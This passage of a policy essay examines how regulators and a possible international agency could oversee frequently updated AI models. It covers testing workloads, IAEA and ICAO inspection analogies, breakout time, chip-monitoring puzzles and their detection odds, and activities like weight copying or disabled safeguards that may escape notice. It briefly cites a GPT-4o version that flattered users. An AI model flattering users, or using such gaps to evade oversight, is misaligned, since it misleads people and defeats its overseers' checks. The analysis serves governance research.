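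The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators where they could see changes as they happened. They would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, which would directly address the problem of many small updates. But to do that, the regulator would need a measure of ability that developers couldn't game, and nobody has a very good one.

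The bill's sponsors describe emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other provisions would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. At its recent pace, OpenAI would replace its leading model about eight times in those 18 months.

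Neither bill is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, is still a discussion draft.

### Forty-three examinations a year

Any rule that requires tests before release needs people to carry them out. Suppose five developers each release a model every six weeks, and an examiner spends four weeks on each. That makes 5 × 52/6, or about 43 examinations a year. The number under way at any time is the number of models arriving each week multiplied by the weeks each one takes:

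L = (5/6) × 4 ≈ 3.3

The examiner therefore needs at least four teams, and four would be only just enough. If models arrive at random times, each one would wait about two weeks on average for one of the four teams, so a four-week test would take about six weeks in all. A fifth team would cut the average wait to about three days. Releases may bunch together more than random arrivals would, since rivals tend to respond to each other's launches.

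A release every six weeks is fairly fast. OpenAI and Anthropic recently replaced their leading models every ten to twelve weeks. At one release every ten weeks, the examiner would have 26 examinations a year, with two under way at once. But those counts leave out cheaper models and updates. If each developer also had to submit a changed version every two weeks, the examiner would have 130 more examinations a year and ten more under way at any time.

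It is hard to establish how long government tests take today. The executive order sets a maximum of 30 days. A draft from May allowed 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In the clearest recent case, OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was limiting GPT-5.6 and began the wider rollout 13 days later, on 9 July. The government may have had the model before the announcement, so its review could have taken longer. Four weeks, close to the maximum, is therefore plausible.

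| Length of review | Where the figure comes from | Models under review at once |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | The limit some in industry wanted | 1.7 |
| 30 days | The signed order | 3.6 |
| 90 days | The May draft | 10.7 |

These figures are still based on five developers that each release a new model every six weeks. If a review took 90 days, each developer would finish two newer models before the government decided on the first.

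The cost looks manageable. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, and 43 assessments of that size would occupy about 26 people for a year. A full examination would also cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, so the staff needed might be several times larger. That would still be small for a federal agency. Finding enough qualified people would probably be harder than paying them.

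The existing US examiner, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a long way from this. It has roughly a tenth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to test each model before release but couldn't block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so a lack of funding could lead to models being released before testing was finished.

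More staff wouldn't solve everything. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, points out that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but still can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. It proposes licensing private verifiers to draw money and talent into the science of testing.

### A clear stop or a constant watch

The best argument for approval is that it puts the burden on the developer before anyone is harmed. Without required approval, an official worried about a model has to find evidence, establish a legal power and act against a product that millions of people already use. The order that shut off Fable 5 showed that acting late is possible, but by Anthropic's account the model had already reached hundreds of millions of people.

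Approval also suits open-weight models better than their critics tend to allow. The published file doesn't change, so the examiner's verdict stays true of that file, though it doesn't cover modified versions. Release is also the last chance to stop the file from spreading. Monitoring after release makes more sense for a served model, because it keeps changing and its provider can still withdraw it.

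Continuous oversight can follow post-training, scaffolding and internal use, none of which a single examination covers well. It also costs more and is more intrusive, since evaluators inside a company would see research that it hides from rivals. Those evaluators might also come to share the company's views. A supervisor who reviews a series of small changes may never find one that justifies refusal, whereas an approval process forces somebody to decide.

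Approval has other risks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that even a voluntary review could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a model, but only with mandatory disclosures and access to the courts. Despite their different politics, both organisations worry about officials who can block a product without explaining why, with good reason, since the US framework is unpublished.

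Regulators can partly avoid this choice, since the FAA, the FDA and the vehicle authorities all combine an initial approval with rules for later changes. For AI, a sensible combination might require a full examination for a new main training run or a new dangerous ability, an agreed plan for routine updates, and a new review whenever the total change since the last full examination passes a limit. Measuring that total would be by far the hardest part.

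### Regulating the developer instead of each model

A regulator could avoid much of this by supervising the company instead of each model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes applying rules to a company based on something like its spending on AI research, not the amount of compute used for one of its models. The regulator would examine how the company tests, secures and uses all its models, including those it never releases. The company's duties would continue when it replaced a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

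Vehicle authorities already do something similar when they certify a manufacturer's system for managing updates. American policy is moving in the same direction. California's heaviest duties depend partly on revenue, and a House draft described by Cybersecurity Dive would have the GAO audit how AI companies protect their model weights. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies, although Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would also override state AI laws.

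The load would also fall. Permanent teams of six at five companies would require 30 people in total, even if releases became twice as frequent.

However, a company with a careful launch process can still release a bad model, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules" and called for mandatory independent evaluations of both models and their development. Supervising the company makes the most sense alongside the power to stop a particular model, which the SAFE AI Act would provide.

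Company-based rules also depend on having a few large companies to supervise. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing from any developer whose systems cross a compute threshold (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), so it would also miss small firms that build on other people's models. Someone with little revenue can download an open-weight model and fine-tune away its safeguards using almost no compute, without asking anyone for approval.

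## How could an international agency oversee models that change between inspections?

Someone who fine-tunes the safeguards out of a downloaded model may live in a different country from its developer, so no national regulator can supervise every version. That is a reason to want an international agency, but the agency would have to learn of a dangerous change while governments could still act. Most proposals borrow from the IAEA and ICAO, the international nuclear and aviation bodies, which have both had to decide how often to carry out checks.

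### How the IAEA sets the time between inspections

The IAEA starts by estimating the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. It pessimistically assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has practised with dummy parts and has finished the rest of the bomb. The 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* gives the conversion times and the agency's goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

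| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 7 to 10 days for metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | Three to 12 months | One year |

The goals roughly follow the conversion times, but they are loosest for the most dangerous material. A state with plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before inspectors are expected to detect the diversion. The IAEA may accept even longer intervals if it is satisfied that a state has no hidden nuclear activity.

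The IAEA's detection goals cover diversions of at least one "significant quantity", such as 8 kg of plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. If that is right, a state could divert enough for a bomb without reaching the amount inspectors aim to detect.

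Nuclear inspectors don't rely only on scheduled visits. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary, they normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and they can make some visits with no notice. Some fuel plants send operating data almost in real time, and inspectors visit on unpredictable dates to check it. Inspection can be continuous at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

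Both editions list the same conversion times because the chemistry did not change in the 21 years between them. An agency overseeing AI would have to revise its equivalent figures constantly, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given change.

### ICAO's move to continuous monitoring

ICAO began its mandatory audits of national regulators in January 1999. In the six-year cycle that ended in 2010, it carried out about 40 a year, enough to visit every member state at least once. Donoghue (2010) explained in *A New Approach* that this cycle was costly and gave every country the same amount of attention. A national regulator could also deteriorate for years between visits without ICAO finding out.

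Since January 2013 ICAO has monitored states continuously. Each state enters information on an online platform, and ICAO checks whether the state has fixed earlier problems, sometimes without a visit. Auditors still visit states, and can do a full or limited audit depending on how much information the state has provided (ICAO Journal, 2010). Information flows continuously, but ICAO has no permanent inspectors in each country and depends heavily on what states report.

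That works fairly well in aviation, where a government has little to gain from hiding dangerous airlines that its own citizens fly on. A government secretly training a military model would have a much stronger reason to leave the platform out of date.

ICAO's move to continuous monitoring was also slow. Member states asked it to study the idea in September 2007, more than five years before the full launch. At its recent pace of one leading model every ten weeks, OpenAI would release about 28 in that time, so an AI agency would have to monitor continuously from the start.

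### Breakout time

In 2025 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, applied the nuclear idea of breakout time to AI in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. Breakout time is the gap between deciding to break a rule and having the forbidden capability. The agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme aimed for a breakout time of about a year. Brundage thinks some specific but important AI changes could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds. But he says that this isn't self-evident, that the most dangerous activities might take months or more, and that "we just don't know yet."

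Inspections can prevent a breakout only if

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(respond) < T(breakout)

Suppose inspectors visit every month and need another month to confirm what they find. Governments then take four months to agree on sanctions, which take another four months to have an effect. The total is 10 months, which is short enough if the breakout time is 12 months. But if the violation is a six-week round of post-training, sanctions would take effect too late even if inspectors noticed it on the first day, because agreeing on sanctions and waiting for them to have an effect takes eight months.

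Governments can sometimes act much faster, as the US did with its order on Fable 5, but that was one government giving an order to a company on its own territory. An international agency can establish the facts without determining what anyone does about them. Brundage points out that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and that the country was bombed anyway.

In the table, notice means the time between the first sign that an inspector could see and the moment the new ability is ready.

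| Activity | Slowest step | What an inspector could see | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | Construction and power supply, from just over a year to about 3.6 years | Building work, permits and cooling equipment, from satellites and public records | A year or more |
| Main training run | The calculation itself, which took 50 days for PaLM | Thousands of chips working together for weeks, if the agency can monitor them | Weeks to months |
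| Post-training | Generating and marking practice answers, over weeks or months | A smaller job on chips that also do other work | Weeks at best |
| Fine-tuning | Collecting examples, then about 200 hours on 20 chips for Orca | An entry in the developer's logs | Days, or none if it happens elsewhere |
| Switching off a safeguard | Somebody's decision to do it | A changed setting, visible only from inside the company | Possibly none |
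| Copying weights | The transfer, about 21 minutes for Kimi K3 on a fast link | A large outgoing transfer, if somebody is watching the network | Minutes |

Surprise visits don't solve the problem for the faster activities. If inspectors arrive at random, once a month on average, the chance of at least one visit during an activity that lasts *t* days is

P = 1 − e^(−t/30)

This gives 81% for a 50-day training run, 24% for 200 hours of fine-tuning and about 0.1% for a one-hour change. Inspectors might still find traces later, such as logs or the new weights, but by then the developer would already have the ability.

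Breakout time can also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. Gan (2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*) modelled a pause in AI development agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, but if it waits until month 24, it needs only 5.7 months because it has many more chips to train on.

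As that period shortens, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to one of them. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months, well short of the five-year pause in the scenario he was testing. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. When the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

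These figures come from assumed national interests, not measurements, so the mechanism is more trustworthy than the dates. In Gan's model, growth in compute shortens the time to catch up, which suggests that a pause should cover new chips as well as new models.

Countries can also leave a treaty legally. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. It ran for 15 years and allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice. If an AI treaty had the same notice period, a country that had already prepared could use those six months to finish a training run, so the treaty would need to restrict preparations as well.

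### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, asks whether each of 24 IAEA tools has a counterpart for chips or for model development, whereas most critics reject an "IAEA for AI" as a whole. She assesses how technically difficult each would be, who would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. She works through three tools in detail and takes no position on whether an AI agency should exist.

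The IAEA's database of public information is the easiest of its tools to copy. Software searches news, scientific journals, company announcements and social media, updates the collection twice a day, and labels each item by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the items. Krawec rates a version for AI oversight as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer. Epoch AI already does part of this job by tracking data centres through satellite images and permits.

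She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States sometimes tell the IAEA more than they have to, and AI developers already publish safety reports on their models. They could also report known misuse or the detailed results of tests in which experts attack the model. But a company can stop reporting when it has something to hide.

Inventories get the lowest rating. Nuclear plants have to give the IAEA an itemised list of their material, and a data centre could similarly list its chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec thinks this would need a central authority with the power to demand the lists, and no such authority exists.

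The tool that is easiest to copy finds only public information, so it misses most post-training and internal use. Inventories have a deeper problem because they can't detect copied weights. The IAEA can tell when plutonium has been taken from a plant by comparing the amount that entered with the amount there now, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place. A chip inventory would still help an agency notice smuggled or diverted chips, but it wouldn't show which model the chips were running.

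Krawec recommends copying the IAEA's practice of checking public information, countries' declarations and its own inspections against one another. This seems to be her most useful suggestion for AI, because a developer would have to keep a deception consistent across all three. But the IAEA draws its conclusions about each country roughly once a year, and in that time OpenAI would replace its leading model about five times.

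### Inspecting projects or certifying regulators

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards for the most advanced AI, inspect the companies and data centres that build it, and help other countries benefit from it. The agency would grow in phases. National safety institutes would first test models and share results, and governments would then agree on standards at AI summits. The agency would check compliance and try out data centre inspections only later.

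A separate agreement on chips would give countries a reason to join, because only those that met the agency's standards could import the newest chips. A registry would list each advanced chip's identity number and location, and random audits would check that the chips were there. Belfield argues that AI hardware is easier to control than nuclear equipment because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. He accepts that a finished model is intangible, but says that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy.

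Belfield's proposed agency would be well placed to find a secret main training run but less able to catch later changes. He expected each leading company to carry out only one or two such runs a year, and the rules he builds on apply to runs above 10^26 calculations. The main weakness, which he acknowledges, is that large improvements in algorithms would make the case for the scheme much weaker. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since he wrote, a result that took 10^26 calculations in September 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 by September 2026, far below the threshold. Belfield also wants national institutes to test models after training and governments to monitor how people use them, so the scheme doesn't depend entirely on counting calculations.

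*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, instead proposes an organisation that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries and their regulators. In Belfield's summary, it would leave the oversight of companies and data centres mostly to them. The proposal is based on the UN agencies for civil aviation (ICAO) and shipping (IMO), and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

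An international agency could keep up with fast software change much better by certifying national regulators than by examining models. A certificate for the quality of a country's rules doesn't go out of date when OpenAI updates ChatGPT. The national regulator is nearby, speaks the language and can have the legal power to see a company's logs. The agency's staff could be small, because only a few countries have leading developers.

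However, if the agency misjudged one regulator, the mistake would affect every company that regulator supervises. The FAA is among the most experienced aviation regulators in the world, and it still certified the 737 MAX. A new government could also weaken a country's rules soon after an audit, a problem that led ICAO to adopt continuous monitoring. The United States, the country that matters most, would be difficult to certify today because it has no federal approval requirement and hasn't published the details of its voluntary review.

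Belfield places the two schemes on a spectrum. He also notes that ICAO and the other models for certification have no equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty behind them. Linking his chip agreement to Trager's certificates would fill that gap, because a country that lost its certificate would also lose access to new chips. The combination looks stronger than either scheme alone, but it would give a great deal of power to the countries that make the chips.

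### Ways to watch continuously

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. There are at least six ways to check these constraints between formal inspections.

**Resident inspectors** work inside a company or data centre every day. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, on the model of federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories. An examiner who could read a developer's logs might notice within hours if someone switched off a safeguard.

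The IAEA's rules give an idea of the staff needed. They cap routine inspection at 50 person-days a year for a reactor, and at 450 or more for a plant that holds plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. At 50 or 450 person-days each, inspecting the 93 large AI data centres that the IEA counts would take about 16 or 140 person-years of 300 days each. For comparison, the IAEA safeguards more than 1,300 facilities and other locations and carried out 2,262 inspections in the year to June 2022, or fewer than two each, according to Hiroshima for Peace. An agency would need people in AI developers' offices as well as in data centres, because engineers change models from their offices.

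**Monitoring of chips** can be automatic. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with undeclared training, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. If a share *f* of the chips is secretly busy, the chance that *n* puzzles find at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips. If a developer secretly used 6,144 of them, as many as Google used for PaLM, 100 puzzles would have a 99.8% chance of detecting it. For a fine-tuning job on 20 chips, the chance would be only 2%. But a machine could easily send another 100 puzzles every hour, and over 200 hours, the time Orca's fine-tuning took, the chance of detection would rise to 98%.

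A missing answer would show that a chip was busy, but not what it was doing. Somebody could also run a small job on chips that the agency doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that finding hidden capacity is the first check to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Current methods can find a large data centre, but it isn't clear that they would find a single rack of servers.

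The agency could detect model changes by keeping a **register of tested versions** and comparing it with the model fingerprints that secure chips report. A new fingerprint wouldn't show whether the change was dangerous, so the agency would still need a rule for which changes require a new test, as national regulators do.

**Incident reports** are the least burdensome option. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, called for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, but a report of a near miss in one country could prompt others to check their own developers.

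Brundage suggests using **automated auditors** to catch details that human inspectors would miss. An AI system could read every log and configuration change inside a company, working as fast as the developer's own software, and pass only its alarms to the agency. Brundage says nobody knows how far this is feasible or for which risks. Trust would also be a problem, since China might suspect that an auditor built on an American model was spying, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one.

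**Technical annexes** keep the details out of the treaty, so that officials can change them without a new round of signatures. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found a range of ideas about how often to revise limits on training compute, from a yearly meeting in Geneva to revisions every couple of months. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a limit reviewed annually could be three times too generous by the next meeting, while one reviewed every two months would be about 20% too generous.

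The European Commission can already update its compute thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a precedent and suggests lowering a limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than its predecessors.

| Design | Cost in secrecy | Cost in sovereignty | Staff |
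|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | High, because foreigners would see unreleased research | High | Dozens to hundreds |
| Monitoring of chips | Low, if chips report only whether they are busy | High for chips in military use | Few, after a large engineering effort |
| Registered versions | Low, since a fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights | Moderate | Few, plus testers |
| Incident reports | Moderate, because a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit | Low | Few |
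| Automated auditors | Potentially very high, because the auditor reads everything | High, if another country built it | Few people, but many chips |
| Amendable annexes | None | Moderate, because a state could face limits that its parliament never approved | A small expert panel |

The IAEA protects secrets mainly through managed access, in which it agrees with a state on ways to hide sensitive details without preventing the check. That may be enough for a data centre. It is harder to see how an inspector could check a new training method without learning it, and a rival company would pay a lot for that knowledge.

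*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a different solution to the problem of trust. A shared technical body would collect declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and could not withhold anything from the United States or China. Each country would also run its own verification. Neither government would need to trust the body's conclusions, but each would receive whatever the inspectors had learned about the other's companies.

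All of this mainly shortens the time to detect a violation. To decide faster, governments would have to agree on a response beforehand. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development above a compute threshold if audits found unacceptable risks. They accept that evaluations can't certify a model as safe, so the institutes would often have to order a pause on uncertain evidence. Such an order might be the fastest response available, but a government whose company was in the lead would have the strongest reason to ignore it.

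### Would rivals accept any of this?

The usual objection is that rivals would never agree to such oversight. The 21 countries that called for control of advanced AI also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passed agreed thresholds. The United States and China, which control most of the world's AI compute, did not sign the call, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. Even Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in an interview with the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

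Chesterman (2026) reports in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that when the UN discussed international oversight of AI at a 2024 summit, there was neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious new institution. He argues that major international institutions come out of crises, as the IAEA did after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Power over AI is also split between governments and a few companies, which have different interests and little reason to act together.

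Secrecy makes agreement between rivals harder still. Gan cites research arguing that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can weaken a country's security. His model leaves out this risk, so it probably makes cooperation look easier than it would be.

But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals while they were still adversaries, and Chesterman himself gives the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as a case of swift action. Brundage thinks almost everyone agrees on some things, such as not wanting AI to escape control or make biological weapons easy to build. Minimum standards on those risks could reassure each side that its rival was taking basic precautions. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of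 the G20.

Many other countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. In November, the day before Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety, a UN scientific panel advised that countries could adapt openly available models instead of building their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel also wanted effective guardrails on the most advanced models. Belfield's agency would attract members by sharing benefits. An agency could similarly attract them by helping them use open models, but this would encourage the spread of weights that it couldn't monitor.

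The strength of the objection depends on what the agency asks to see. Satellites already find most large data centres, so the United States and China would give up little by declaring them. They would give up somewhat more by accepting puzzles that reveal only whether a chip is busy, especially in military facilities. Resident inspectors in a developer's offices would be the hardest to accept, but they would also be the most likely to notice a switched-off safeguard. Any agreement the two countries reached soon would therefore probably cover construction and large training runs, and leave the faster changes to each country's own regulators.
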